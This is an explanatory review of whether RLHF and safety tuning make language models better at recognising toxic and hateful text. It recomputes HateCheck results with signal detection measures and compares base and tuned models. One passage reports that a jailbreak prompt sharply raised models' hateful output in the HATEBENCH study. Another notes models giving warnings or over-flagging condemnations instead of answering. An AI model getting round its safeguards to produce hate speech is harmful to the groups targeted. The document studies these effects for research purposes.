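# RLHF, safety tuning and language models' ability to recognise toxic content

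## What does it mean for a language model to recognise toxic text?

Toxic content is abusive, insulting, threatening or hateful text. It includes hate speech, which attacks people for belonging to a protected group, such as a race, a religion or a sex. Websites have searched for toxic text automatically for years, mostly with classifiers that engineers trained for that task on hand-labelled posts. A large language model of the kind behind ChatGPT can recognise it without special training when someone pastes in a post and asks whether it is hateful. Chat models are often good at this, but researchers disagree about why. Some credit reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which helps turn a raw language model into an assistant. Others credit the models' size, toxic text in their initial training data, or particular examples in their later training.

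Whether a language model is good at recognising toxic text depends largely on what "good" means. A classifier that labels more texts as toxic will catch more of the toxic ones, even if it is no better at telling them from harmless ones.

### From base model to chat model

In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers train a network on a very large collection of text, most of it from the web, to predict each next token (a word or a piece of one). The result is a base model, which continues text rather than answering it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a base model that is asked for the capital of France and continues with the same question about Germany and Italy, because a list of questions is a plausible continuation.

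Instruction tuning comes next. The prediction task stays the same, but the text now consists of instructions paired with good responses, and only the response tokens count towards the error. The examples follow a fixed layout called the chat template, which puts special markers around the user's and assistant's turns. After this stage, the model answers "Paris".

RLHF then works on the instruction-tuned model. The standard recipe goes back to Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, who used it at OpenAI to turn the base model GPT-3 into InstructGPT. Contractors compare responses to the same prompt and mark which they prefer. A separate network, the reward model, takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, and its training pushes the number for the preferred response above the number for the rejected one:

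loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

Here r is the reward model's score, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The language model then writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm (usually proximal policy optimisation, or PPO) makes high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty keeps the model close to its instruction-tuned starting point.

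A "round" of RLHF is one pass through that loop, in which developers collect new comparisons, train a new reward model and then train the language model further. Ouyang and colleagues noted that the loop can repeat indefinitely. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's account of its own models, describes five successive versions, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5. Annotators delivered comparisons in weekly batches, over a million in total. Meta needed fresh comparisons because each new version wrote differently from the last, and a reward model soon loses accuracy on text unlike its training data. Meta also kept two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. Leading models now go through many more rounds, according to Lambert, but outsiders usually cannot count them because the developers have not published the full details.

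Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on the same kind of preference pairs, without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. Many developers now add a further stage of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes an open model family that goes through instruction tuning, DPO and this last stage, with a copy of the model released after each. These copies let researchers test one model before and after a single stage. However, the late part of Olmo 3's base training already contained instruction data, so even the "base" model may have had some practice at following instructions.

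Safety tuning cuts across these stages. It is whatever part of the tuning aims to stop a model from producing or assisting harmful content.

RLHF does not require asking the language model whether a text is toxic. The reward model has to score abusive responses below civil ones, so the process does involve a judgement about toxicity, but a separate network makes it, and it affects the chat model only by shaping what that model writes. As a partial exception, classification tasks made up 3.5% of the prompts in Ouyang and colleagues' comparison data. Whether this training also improves a model's judgement of other people's writing is an empirical question.

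### Recognising, producing and refusing

Recognition means judging correctly whether a given text is toxic. It differs from production, which is writing toxic text, and from refusal, which is declining to deal with a request at all, although people confuse the three. A novelist can write a bigot's dialogue and still recognise it as toxic. A chat model may refuse to deal with any message that contains a slur, even one from a moderator who needs to know whether a text is toxic.

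In *HATEBENCH*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2025) prompted six language models for statements about 34 identity groups and sorted the 11,016 outputs by hand into hate, non-hate and refusals. With ordinary prompts, 340 of 3,672 outputs were hateful. With a jailbreak prompt (a text designed to get round a model's safeguards), 3,301 of 7,344 were. The jailbreak prompt changed the models' behaviour but not their weights, so the models had the same stored information about hateful text in both conditions.

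Studies of production therefore cannot settle questions about recognition, and they do not even agree among themselves. Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity*, gave 2,400 prompts to four base models and to the instruction-tuned versions from the same developers, and had a separate classifier score the continuations. The toxic share fell in every pair:

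- Llama-2-7B, from 9.2% to 6.3%
- Llama-3.1-8B, from 7.8% to 4.1%
- Gemma-2B, from 5.0% to 1.1%
- Gemma-2-2B, from 6.6% to 0.6%

They then trained the tuned Gemma-2B a little further on Dolly, a set of 15,000 ordinary instruction examples with no deliberately toxic content. Its rate of toxic output rose from 1.1% to 8.8%, well above that of the original base model. Such bland examples probably changed what the model writes without erasing its grasp of what an insult is, but the experiment did not test whether it could still judge a text.

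In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) followed four models (three sizes of Pythia, and Llama-7B) through instruction tuning and then through PPO or DPO, using a public dataset of human preferences. Toxicity rose slightly after instruction tuning and fell again after preference training, for a negligible net change. They attribute the rise to imitating the preferred responses, 5.7% of which were highly toxic, and the fall to training on comparisons between these and the rejected responses, 8.6% of which were highly toxic.

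Even if both studies had found a large fall in abuse, this would not show that the models had become better at spotting it. A model may also write less abuse because it has picked up a bland style, with no change in its ability to spot abuse. Both studies also relied on automatic scorers, which Shen and colleagues found can do worse on newer models' text. Google's Perspective, the scorer Li and colleagues used, correctly classified 81.5% of GPT-3.5's non-hateful outputs but only 46.3% of GPT-4's, partly because GPT-4 swore more in harmless sentences.

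### Getting a verdict out of a chat model

To use a chat model as a classifier, a researcher writes a prompt that contains the text and a question, such as "Is this text hateful? Answer Yes or No." If the prompt includes no labelled examples, the test is zero-shot. The simplest way to read the result is to let the model write its answer and look for "Yes" or "No" in it. If the model hedges or refuses, the researcher has to decide how to count the response.

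The alternative is to read the probabilities that the model assigns to "Yes" and "No" as the next word, instead of its written answer. The difference between their logarithms gives a graded score, which is strongly positive for a confident yes and near zero when the two answers are about equally likely. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, used this method to test whether models can tell human writing from AI writing, and the precautions in that study also apply to toxicity. Laubrock added up the probabilities of the different spellings of each answer word, asked every question with the options in both orders and averaged the results, and left out of the main comparisons any condition in which a model put less than 30% of its probability on the two words. The 30% cutoff matters most for base models, which are not specifically trained to answer questions. On one true-or-false task,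 the two Gemma 3 base models put only 18% and 25% of their probability on the permitted answers.

Prompt format can also distort comparisons between chat-tuned and base models. A chat-tuned model normally receives its question inside the chat template, while a base model gets plain text. If the tuned model does better, the template may be the reason. Laubrock therefore compared each tuned model with its base model on the same plain prompt.

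A preference for one answer word can also skew a model's results. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked models whether using a certain tool was wise in a given situation, then asked again in reversed wordings where "No" meant going ahead. Of the 16 models they tested this way, four had looked reluctant to act mainly because they favoured the word "No". The other twelve stayed reluctant under either wording. In a toxicity test where "Yes" means toxic, a preference for "No" would make a model look lenient for reasons unrelated to toxicity.

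### HateCheck

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020), in *HateCheck*, built a test set aimed at the known weak points of hate speech classifiers. They define hate speech as abuse targeted at a protected group, or at its members for being part of it. After reviewing earlier research and interviewing 21 employees of organisations that deal with online hate, they wrote 29 small tests, each for one kind of sentence. Eighteen cover forms of hate, including threats, slurs, dehumanising descriptions and deliberate misspellings. The other eleven cover harmless sentences that resemble hate on the surface:

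- a slur that members of the targeted group have reclaimed
- ordinary swearing
- neutral or kind statements that name a group ("I love immigrants", set against "I hate immigrants")
- negated hate, as in a sentence saying that nobody in a group deserves to die
- replies that quote a hateful remark in order to condemn it
- abuse of things, such as cauliflower, or of groups without protected status, such as artists

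The researchers made most cases by filling templates with the names of seven groups, including women, Muslims and disabled people. The sentences average about nine words. Five annotators checked each case. If fewer than four agreed with the intended label, the researchers dropped the case and every other case from the same templates. That left 3,728 cases, of which 2,563 (68.8%) are hateful and 1,165 are not.

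To keep its labels clean, HateCheck leaves out humour and anything that depends on the surrounding conversation. It excludes humour because people disagree about when a joke is hateful. Röttger and colleagues warn that a good score shows only the absence of particular weaknesses.

### Measuring recognition

Recall is the share of toxic texts that a classifier flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless texts that it flags. Plain accuracy mixes the two in proportions that depend on the test set, which is a real nuisance with HateCheck: a program that labels every sentence hateful scores 68.8%. Balanced accuracy removes the problem by averaging the accuracy on toxic texts and the accuracy on harmless ones,

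balanced accuracy = (recall + 1 − false-alarm rate) / 2

so the program that flags everything gets 50%.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) needs graded scores. It is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Computing it doesn't require a cut-off, so it measures only discrimination, which is how well the scores separate toxic from harmless text. It does not measure where the classifier draws its line, so two models with identical AUROC can behave very differently, as Cacioli (2026) points out in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*.

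When only yes-or-no answers are available, signal detection theory can still separate discrimination from threshold. The theory comes from research on human perception. It treats each text as producing some amount of evidence for "toxic", with one bell curve of evidence for harmless texts and another, further along, for toxic ones. The classifier says "toxic" when the evidence passes a threshold. Two formulas recover the picture from the observed rates:

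d′ = z(recall) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −0.5 × [z(recall) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. The distance between the two curves is d′, or discrimination, and the position of the threshold is c. A classifier with a positive c tends to label texts non-toxic, while one with a negative c tends to label them toxic.

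Two invented classifiers show how recall can differ when discrimination is the same. Classifier A flags 69% of toxic texts and 7% of harmless ones. Its z-values are 0.496 and −1.476, which gives d′ = 1.97 and c = 0.49. Classifier B flags 93% of toxic texts and 31% of harmless ones. Its z-values are 1.476 and −0.496, which gives the same d′ but c = −0.49. B's recall is 24 points higher only because it has a lower threshold for flagging text. On HateCheck, which has more hateful cases than non-hateful ones, B would also have higher accuracy, at 85.5% against 76.5%. Anyone who looked only at recall and accuracy would wrongly conclude that B is better at recognising hate speech.

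Real classifiers do this too. When Röttger and colleagues introduced HateCheck, they tested four systems on it: the commercial tools Perspective and SiftNinja, and two copies of BERT, a small language model that predates chat models, each fine-tuned on a different set of labelled tweets. The rest can be calculated from their published accuracies for hateful and non-hateful cases.

| System | Recall | False-alarm rate | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | d′ | c |
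|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, Davidson tweets | 75.5% | 64.0% | 63.2% | 55.8% | 0.33 | −0.52 |
| BERT, Founta tweets | 65.5% | 51.5% | 60.2% | 57.0% | 0.36 | −0.22 |
| Perspective | 89.5% | 51.8% | 76.6% | 68.9% | 1.21 | −0.65 |
| SiftNinja | 9.0% | 13.4% | 33.2% | 47.8% | −0.23 | 1.22 |

The BERT copy trained on the Davidson tweets has ten points more recall than the other copy, and higher accuracy, but it is no better at distinguishing toxic text from non-toxic text. Like that copy, Perspective has a low threshold for labelling text toxic, but its extra recall comes with a higher d′, which means it also distinguishes the two better.

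Both formulas assume that the two bell curves have the same width. Cacioli found unequal widths in every condition of an experiment on factual questions, with a stronger imbalance in two instruction-tuned models than in a base model. When the widths differ, moving the threshold also changes d′ a little, so a small difference in d′ between a base model and its tuned version doesn't prove that tuning changed the model's ability to recognise toxic text. AUROC is safer when graded scores are available. The threshold c depends on the texts in the test, and Dong and colleagues warn against comparing it across benchmarks. HateCheck's harmless cases are unusually provocative, so a model that wrongly flags many of them may still judge ordinary posts reasonably.

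A test that contains only harmful texts cannot measure whether a model can tell them from harmless ones. Li and colleagues gave their models 983 descriptions of morally wrong actions and asked whether each was against human morality. The models missed 56.8% on average before tuning, and 38.3% (with PPO) or 40.3% (with DPO) afterwards. They may have become better at recognising immoral actions, but their agreement with stereotypes also rose, from below 40% to above 80%, and Li and colleagues suspect a general tendency to agree with the user. A model that had only learned to say "yes" more often would show both changes.

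Training can move a model's threshold without changing its discrimination. Dong and colleagues trained four models to imitate altered copies of themselves, which made the models more likely to answer "yes, act" with no significant change in discrimination. When they trained on correct answers instead, discrimination rose and the threshold also moved.

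## Where does the claim that RLHF helps come from?

Kumarage, Bhattacharjee and Garland (2024), in *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Combat Online Hate*, compared three chat models on HateCheck and found that GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model behind ChatGPT at the time, was the most accurate. They said they expected this because GPT-3.5 had gone through many rounds of RLHF since November 2022 and had more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) than the other two. Their results show that some chat models recognise hate speech well, but not that RLHF is the reason. Most of GPT-3.5's lead over the runner-up probably comes from a different threshold for labelling text hateful.

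### The experiment

The other two models were Llama-2-7B-chat, from Meta, and Falcon-7B-instruct, from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. Both have about seven billion parameters, and their model families ranked high on a public leaderboard of open models. Kumarage and colleagues used a fixed version of GPT-3.5, gpt-3.5-turbo-0613, so that others could repeat the work. Over two weeks in September and October 2023, they gave each model the HateCheck sentences zero-shot, with a short prompt in which they asked whether the text was hateful and told the model to answer only Yes or No.

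The models did not always answer as instructed. When a model added an explanation, the researchers searched the response by hand for words such as "hateful" or "not hateful". When a model's safeguards produced a warning about offensive language instead of an answer, they counted the warning as "hateful", which can raise both recall and the false-alarm rate.

| Model | Accuracy | Recall on hateful text | Recall on harmless text | False-alarm rate |
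|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Llama 2 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| Falcon | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.44 |

Falcon flagged 43% of the hateful sentences and 44% of the harmless ones, so its answers were almost unrelated to whether a sentence was hateful. Kumarage and colleagues describe this as worse than random guessing, but flagging 43% of sentences at random would score about the same.

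Llama 2 missed 0.2% of the hateful sentences. GPT-3.5 missed slightly more, and 47.6% of its misses concerned women, one of the seven groups in the test. Kumarage and colleagues call the 47.6% an error rate, but GPT-3.5's figures for the seven groups add up to about 100%, so they must be shares of its misses. Llama 2 made more mistakes than GPT-3.5 on harmless text, and both models often flagged sentences that quote or mention hate speech to condemn it.

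Kumarage and colleagues concluded from Llama 2's false alarms that it relied on surface cues, such as swear words and the names of groups, but that can only be part of the explanation. Röttger and colleagues wrote every harmless case as a minimal change to a hateful one, so the two often share a group name or a slur. A model that reacted only to those words would flag hateful and harmless sentences at similar rates, but Llama 2 flagged nearly all of the hateful ones and about half of the harmless ones.

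Kumarage and colleagues explained Llama 2's lead over Falcon differently from GPT-3.5's lead over both. They pointed to the tuning that turned Llama 2's base model into a chat model, and to Meta's decision to leave toxic text in the pretraining data. Meta's paper, *Llama 2*, gives hate speech classification as an example of a task the unfiltered data would help with. Kumarage and colleagues ran no experiment to test any of these explanations.

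### How RLHF could teach recognition

People who compare a model's responses tend to reject abusive ones, so their choices contain information about what is harmful. A reward model has to learn some of that information to predict the choices, and the chat model may learn it too when it is trained to score well on the reward model. After many rounds, the chat model would have learned indirectly from a very large number of human judgements about harm, and it might use what it learned when someone asks whether a post is hateful.

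*Llama 2* gives enough detail to judge how much of this is plausible. To compare responses for safety, annotators wrote a prompt meant to draw out a bad response, then chose the safer of two responses under written guidelines. Meta built the safety reward model from a copy of the chat model, replacing the part that predicts the next word with one that outputs a score. The reward model agreed with the annotators on 94.3% of the pairs in which they had called one response significantly better, and on 55.3% of those in which they saw little or no difference. Meta also used it to filter responses, flagging any with a safety score below 0.15. At that cut-off, 89% of the flagged responses were unsafe, but the model caught only 55% of the unsafe ones. It can therefore classify harmful responses, though imperfectly.

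The chat model also has to learn to tell requests apart, so that it can refuse to write a scam email and agree to write a cover letter. *Optimus* (2025) describes a toxicity classifier that relies on this ability. The classifier uses Llama-2-Chat's refusals as its signal, with no training on labelled toxic text.

The claim that RLHF helps is weakest where it infers correct labels from good responses. The reward scores the response to a prompt and doesn't label any text inside the prompt. If a user pastes in an abusive message and asks for help with a reply, a calm and useful draft earns a high reward whether or not the model could have identified the message as hate speech under HateCheck's definition. To reward correct labels directly, developers would need prompts that ask for labels and annotators who prefer the correct ones. Such prompts were rare in the InstructGPT data.

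Recognising a harmful request is also a different skill from recognising toxic text. In one of Meta's training demonstrations, a user asks for a brutal, sweary roast and the model declines. The request itself abuses nobody, so a toxicity classifier should not flag it. Meta's safety prompts also covered crimes such as theft, as well as unqualified medical, financial and legal advice. A model could get much better at refusing requests for unqualified tax advice without getting any better at recognising slurs.

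Even in Meta's safety data, only 18% of the pairs compared a safe response with an unsafe one. Both responses were safe in 47% and both were unsafe in 35%. From the annotators' choices in that other 82%, the reward model could still learn about degrees of harm, or about tone, but not directly about where harm begins.

Some of the relevant knowledge was probably in the model before RLHF. Meta started its reward models from chat model checkpoints so that both models would benefit from what pretraining had taught them. Meta also found that the chat model quickly learned to write detailed safe responses from supervised examples, and switched to RLHF after collecting only a few thousand. This speed suggests that the model could already make many of the necessary distinctions, though Meta did not test this.

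RLHF could also change a model's verdicts without making it better at recognising toxic content. If annotators prefer oversensitive responses to ones that excuse hate, training will favour "Yes, this is hateful" in doubtful cases.

### Too many differences between three models

The direct way to test the claim is to compare one model before and after RLHF. Kumarage and colleagues did not test any base models, even though Meta had released base versions of Llama 2, and they did not compare versions of an instruction-tuned model with and without RLHF. Their three models came from three developers and differed in pretraining data, tuning data and tuning method.

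Kumarage and colleagues also did not know how many rounds of RLHF GPT-3.5 had received. OpenAI's announcement of ChatGPT (2022) mentions "several iterations" but gives no number, and it predates the version they tested, which OpenAI released in June 2023. Llama 2's chat models went through five documented versions, so it is unclear whether GPT-3.5 had more.

The number of RLHF rounds would not mean much, because developers do different things in a round. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues took most of their comparisons from the supervised model and only some from models they had already trained with PPO. Meta used rejection sampling for its first four versions of Llama 2 and did not introduce PPO until later. In rejection sampling, the model writes several responses to a prompt, the reward model picks the best, and the model trains to imitate it. Only the largest Llama 2 model, with 70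 billion parameters, generated these responses, and the smaller models trained on the selected ones. The seven-billion-parameter model tested on HateCheck had therefore learned partly by imitating a model ten times its size, which makes it hard to separate the effect of RLHF from the effect of scale even within Llama 2.

GPT-3.5's size is uncertain too, because OpenAI has not published it. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) describes a way to estimate it from the model's outputs. Before choosing each token, a typical language model produces a list of d numbers, which a fixed matrix turns into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The vocabulary may have 100,000 tokens, but the scores can vary in only d independent ways. Anyone who collects more than d sets of scores will therefore find that the later sets are combinations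 of the earlier ones, and the point where this starts reveals d.

Finlayson and colleagues used nearly 6,000 outputs of GPT-3.5 to find that its width, d, was at most about 4,600 to 4,650. They guessed that the true value was 4,096, because developers usually choose powers of two and any corrupted outputs would push the estimate up. Most known models of that width have around seven billion parameters, about the same as the Llama 2 and Falcon models in the comparison. The estimate is for a version of GPT-3.5 from early 2024, and the earlier version tested on HateCheck may have been different. The parameter estimate also counts only active parameters, so the total could be much higher if GPT-3.5 has a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only part of the network for each token. GPT-3.5 may well have been the largest of the three models, but Kumarage and colleagues had no published figure to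 show it.

The gap between Llama 2 and Falcon is also hard to interpret. Both had been tuned to follow instructions, so that cannot explain why one did well and the other failed. The cause might be the kind of tuning, including the data used for it, or the pretraining.

### Better discrimination or a lower threshold?

Llama 2's accuracy of 0.83 on HateCheck is less impressive than it looks, because a program that calls everything hateful would score 0.69. Kumarage and colleagues also report F1, the harmonic mean of recall and precision, where precision is the share of flagged texts that are hateful. The program would have a precision of 0.69 and a recall of 1, giving it an F1 of 0.81, compared with Llama 2's 0.89 on hateful text.

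Signal detection theory allows a fairer comparison. For GPT-3.5, the formulas for discrimination (d′) and threshold (c) give

d′ = z(0.98) − z(0.27) = 2.05 + 0.61 ≈ 2.7

c = −0.5 × [z(0.98) + z(0.27)] = −0.5 × (2.05 − 0.61) ≈ −0.7

Llama 2's published recall of 1.00 can't be used directly, because z(1) is infinite. Any recall of at least 0.995 rounds to 1.00, but the 0.2% miss rate implies 0.998, or about five missed sentences out of 2,563. The model was right 99% of the time when it answered "not hateful", which fits a recall of 0.998. A recall of 0.995 would have meant about 13 misses and a precision of 98% on harmless text. The table covers both recall values and two longer prompts that Kumarage and colleagues tried on GPT-3.5.

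| Model and prompt | Recall | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, short prompt | 0.98 | 0.27 | 2.67 | −0.72 |
| GPT-3.5, prompt with added context | 0.85 | 0.18 | 1.95 | −0.06 |
| GPT-3.5, chain-of-thought prompt | 0.81 | 0.21 | 1.68 | −0.04 |
| Llama 2, if recall was 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.54 | 2.48 | −1.34 |
| Llama 2, if recall was 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.54 | 2.78 | −1.49 |
| Falcon | 0.43 | 0.44 | −0.03 | 0.16 |

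On the short prompt, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 were about equally good at telling hateful from harmless text. The main difference was that Llama 2 had a much lower threshold for calling a sentence hateful. If GPT-3.5 kept its d′ of 2.67 but lowered its threshold to −1.4, it would flag 99.7% of the hateful sentences and 53% of the harmless ones, for an accuracy of 0.83, which is almost exactly Llama 2's result. If Llama 2 had GPT-3.5's threshold, its accuracy would be between 0.89 and 0.91.

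This leaves little difference in discrimination for extra rounds of RLHF to explain. They might explain why GPT-3.5 has a more moderate threshold, but that would not mean RLHF made it better at recognising hate speech. Of the three models, only Falcon had clearly different discrimination, and Kumarage and colleagues did not name RLHF as the reason.

Both successful models did far better than the older classifiers. Perspective had a d′ of 1.21 on the same test, with nearly as many false alarms as Llama 2. The successful models therefore have a real ability that needs explaining. The comparison may slightly overstate the newer models' advantage, because Röttger and colleagues put the HateCheck sentences online with their labels, and the chat models may have trained on some of them.

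Changing only the prompt had a larger effect than switching between GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 0.89 to 0.84 with a longer prompt that added context, and to 0.80 with one that used chain of thought, which asks a model to reason step by step. The corresponding falls in d′ were about 0.7 and 1.0. The model's weights and RLHF training were the same throughout. Kumarage and colleagues had expected both prompts to help. They suggest that the longer prompts may have obscured the task, or that important information got lost in the middle. They tried these prompts only on GPT-3.5, so the ranking of the three models might depend on the wording too.

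### The published AUROC

Kumarage and colleagues also report an AUROC of 0.85 for GPT-3.5, 0.73 for Llama 2 and 0.49 for Falcon. These figures come from yes-or-no answers, for which AUROC equals balanced accuracy. Balanced accuracy depends on the threshold, unlike a true AUROC, so the gap between GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 need not contradict the finding that they discriminate about equally well.

Muschelli (2019), in *ROC and AUC with a Binary Predictor*, gives the proof. Take one hateful and one harmless text at random, and write R for recall and F for the false-alarm rate. The classifier ranks them correctly if it flags only the hateful one, which happens with probability R(1 − F). If it flags both or neither, the texts tie and count half. Adding these up gives

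R(1 − F) + ½[RF + (1 − R)(1 − F)] = ½(R + 1 − F)

which is balanced accuracy. For Llama 2 this comes to (1.00 + 0.46) / 2 = 0.73, exactly the published figure. The same sum gives 0.855 for GPT-3.5 and 0.495 for Falcon, which match the published values to within rounding.

Muschelli warns that such figures can mislead, partly because the result depends on how the software treats ties. On one small example, most programs gave an AUROC of 0.60, but a command in the statistics package Stata that gave no credit for ties returned 0.36. A more fundamental problem is that a yes-or-no classifier supplies only one point on the curve that AUROC is meant to summarise. A different threshold would give a different point, and so a different "AUROC", even if the model's underlying judgement were the same.

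Under the bell-curve model, the estimated full AUROC is the share of the standard bell curve below d′/√2. This gives about 0.97 for GPT-3.5 and between 0.96 and 0.98 for Llama 2, so the published 12-point gap between them almost disappears.

### How far to trust the calculation

These estimates assume that the evidence is equally spread out for hateful and harmless texts. Lages (2024), in *A hierarchical signal detection model with unequal variance for binary responses*, explains that a single pair of rates cannot test this assumption, because unequal spreads leave three unknowns (the distance between the curves, the threshold and the ratio of the spreads) and only two observed numbers. The assumption often fails in experiments on human perception. *Correcting for unequal variance in signal detection models using response time* notes that people's internal signal often varies more when a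 target is present than when it is absent.

Lages's version of the formula multiplies the z-value for recall by the spread of the hateful texts and sets the spread of the harmless ones to 1. If the hateful texts spread out 25% more, the distance between the curves becomes 3.2 for GPT-3.5 and 3.5 for Llama 2, taking Llama 2's recall as 0.998. If they spread out 20% less, the distances are 2.3 and 2.2. Llama 2 is slightly ahead in the first case and slightly behind in the second, so the calculation doesn't show which model discriminates better. The texts may not follow a pair of bell curves at all, since HateCheck's harmless sentences range from "I love immigrants" to quotations of hate speech.

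The estimate for Llama 2 also rests on about five missed sentences. Even if the sentences were independent, the margin of error on its d′ would be roughly ±0.3, and many of them are near-copies made from the same templates. For GPT-3.5, Kumarage and colleagues list miss rates of 0.6% for hate aimed at individuals and 0.3% for hate aimed at groups in general, which cannot both be right if its recall was 0.98. Its precision of 0.93 on harmless text suggests about 64 misses, or 2.5%, and a d′ of about 2.6.

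Graded scores would avoid most of these problems. Anyone can download the weights of Llama 2 and Falcon and compute such scores, which would give a true AUROC for both models and their base versions.

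## Do chat-tuned models classify better than base models?

When prompted, chat-tuned models usually label harmful text more accurately than their base models. Part of the difference may come from following instructions, because a base model can fail by not answering the question. The chat-tuned models also seem to be better at telling harmful text from harmless text, at least in three model families that IBM researchers tested in 2025. It is much less clear that RLHF in particular causes the improvement, or that more rounds of it would help.

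### GPT-3 and its successors

In *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), Liang, Bommasani and colleagues ran 30 language models from 12 organisations through a common set of tests known as HELM. One test, on which guessing scores 50%, used CivilComments, a collection of reader comments from news sites that people had labelled for toxicity. Each prompt showed the model five comments labelled "true" for toxic or "false" for not toxic, followed by a new comment to label. A base model can attempt this without understanding any instruction, because after five labelled examples the most likely next word is another "true" or "false".

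| Model | Type | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 (OpenAI) | instruction-tuned | 66.8% |
| Anthropic-LM v4-s3 (52 billion parameters) | instruction-tuned | 61.0% |
| BLOOM (176 billion) | base | about 61% |
| TNLG v2 (530 billion) | base | 60.1% |
| GPT-3 davinci (175 billion) | base | at most 53.2% |
| OPT (175 billion) | base | 50.2% |

Tuning was neither necessary for a score of about 60% nor enough to produce one. The original GPT-3 barely beat guessing, and its instruction-tuned successor did at least 13 points better. But two very large base models matched the tuned Anthropic model, and none of the much smaller instruction-tuned OpenAI models that Liang and colleagues tested scored above 55%.

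We also can't assume that text-davinci-002 differs from GPT-3 only in its tuning. Liang and colleagues note that very little was known about how OpenAI built it, and its training data and size may have differed. Its lead was also fragile. Its accuracy fell from 66.8% to 46.3% when they counted an answer as correct only if it stayed correct after changes to the comment, such as a switch of dialect.

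HELM's accuracy figures also don't show whether the models that scored near 50% couldn't tell toxic comments from harmless ones or just gave the same answer nearly every time.

### When a base model doesn't answer the question

The main problem with comparing base and chat-tuned models is that the test also measures whether a model can answer in the required format. If a base model continues the text instead of answering, the researcher has to mark the output wrong or discard it, even though the model may have had the information it needed to classify the text.

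Invalid answers are common even among models used for this task. *Hate Personified* (2024) reports that when several models were asked to label posts with a plain prompt, most returned some noisy or badly formatted output. Flan-T5-Base, an instruction-tuned model with 250 million parameters, gave 85 invalid answers on about 11,000 posts, while Llama 3, with eight billion parameters, gave 1,971. The smaller model also had the higher F1, at 0.65 against 0.44, but this probably doesn't mean it knew more about hate speech.

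Showing examples in the prompt helps, because the model can copy the pattern. HELM did this, yet the base model OPT got only 50.2% on CivilComments. OPT was right about 95% of the time when sorting IMDB film reviews by sentiment, so it could evidently learn a two-way labelling task from a few examples. This suggests that format was not the whole problem on CivilComments. The comparison isn't decisive, because some formats may still suit a base model better than others.

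Another remedy is to compare the probabilities each model assigns to the answer words. A third is to train a small classifier on each model's internal activations, so that the model doesn't have to generate an answer. If the gap between base and chat-tuned models disappeared under these methods, it would have been mostly due to how the models format their answers.

### Three model families before and after tuning

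In *A Comprehensive Evaluation framework of Alignment Techniques for LLMs*, Azmat, Abbas and colleagues (2025) tested base and tuned versions of Meta's Llama 3 8B, IBM's Granite 3.3 8B and Mistral 7B. The models had to judge whether a language model's response to a user's prompt was harmful. Harm here covers more than hate speech. In BeaverTails, one of the test sets, human annotators used 14 categories of harm, including hate speech, privacy violations, self-harm and animal abuse.

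The researchers tested the base models both zero-shot and with four labelled examples. They also reported AUROC, computed from the probabilities of the answer words, which makes this study a much better test of discrimination than HELM.

| Test set | Model | Base, zero-shot | Base, four examples | Tuned, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | Llama 3 8B | 0.520 | 0.617 | 0.811 |
| BeaverTails | Granite 3.3 8B | 0.778 | 0.719 | 0.875 |
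| BeaverTails | Mistral 7B | 0.555 | 0.463 | 0.809 |
| SafeRLHF | Llama 3 8B | 0.657 | 0.652 | 0.794 |
| SafeRLHF | Granite 3.3 8B | 0.677 | 0.592 | 0.861 |
| SafeRLHF | Mistral 7B | 0.657 | 0.462 | 0.702 |
| XSTest responses | Llama 3 8B | 0.596 | 0.680 | 0.752 |
| XSTest responses | Granite 3.3 8B | 0.681 | 0.780 | 0.961 |
| XSTest responses | Mistral 7B | 0.528 | 0.630 | 0.817 |

The tuned model outperformed the base model in all nine comparisons, even when the base model used its better prompt. The tuned model's lead ranged from 0.05 to 0.25 and averaged 0.15.

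Tuning also moved the thresholds in a direction that people might not expect of safety training. The false-alarm rates below follow from the recall, precision and accuracy that Azmat and colleagues published for BeaverTails.

| Model | Recall | False-alarm rate | F1 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, base | 91% | 79% | 0.734 | 0.520 |
| Llama 3 8B, tuned | 65% | 19% | 0.725 | 0.811 |
| Granite 3.3 8B, base | 55% | 20% | 0.637 | 0.778 |
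| Granite 3.3 8B, tuned | 71% | 10% | 0.799 | 0.875 |
| Mistral 7B, base | 94% | 86% | 0.725 | 0.555 |
| Mistral 7B, tuned | 23% | 2% | 0.371 | 0.809 |

The base versions of Llama and Mistral classified nearly everything as harmful. After tuning, both flagged far less, and Mistral flagged so little that its F1 halved. The tuned Mistral's AUROC was still almost the same as the tuned Llama's, so it could rank the responses about as well, and a lower cut-off on its scores would have caught many more of the harmful ones. Azmat and colleagues describe the Mistral models as consistently underperforming, which is true of the tuned model's yes-or-no answers but not of its ranking. Granite clearly improved with tuning, since its recall rose while its false-alarm rate fell.

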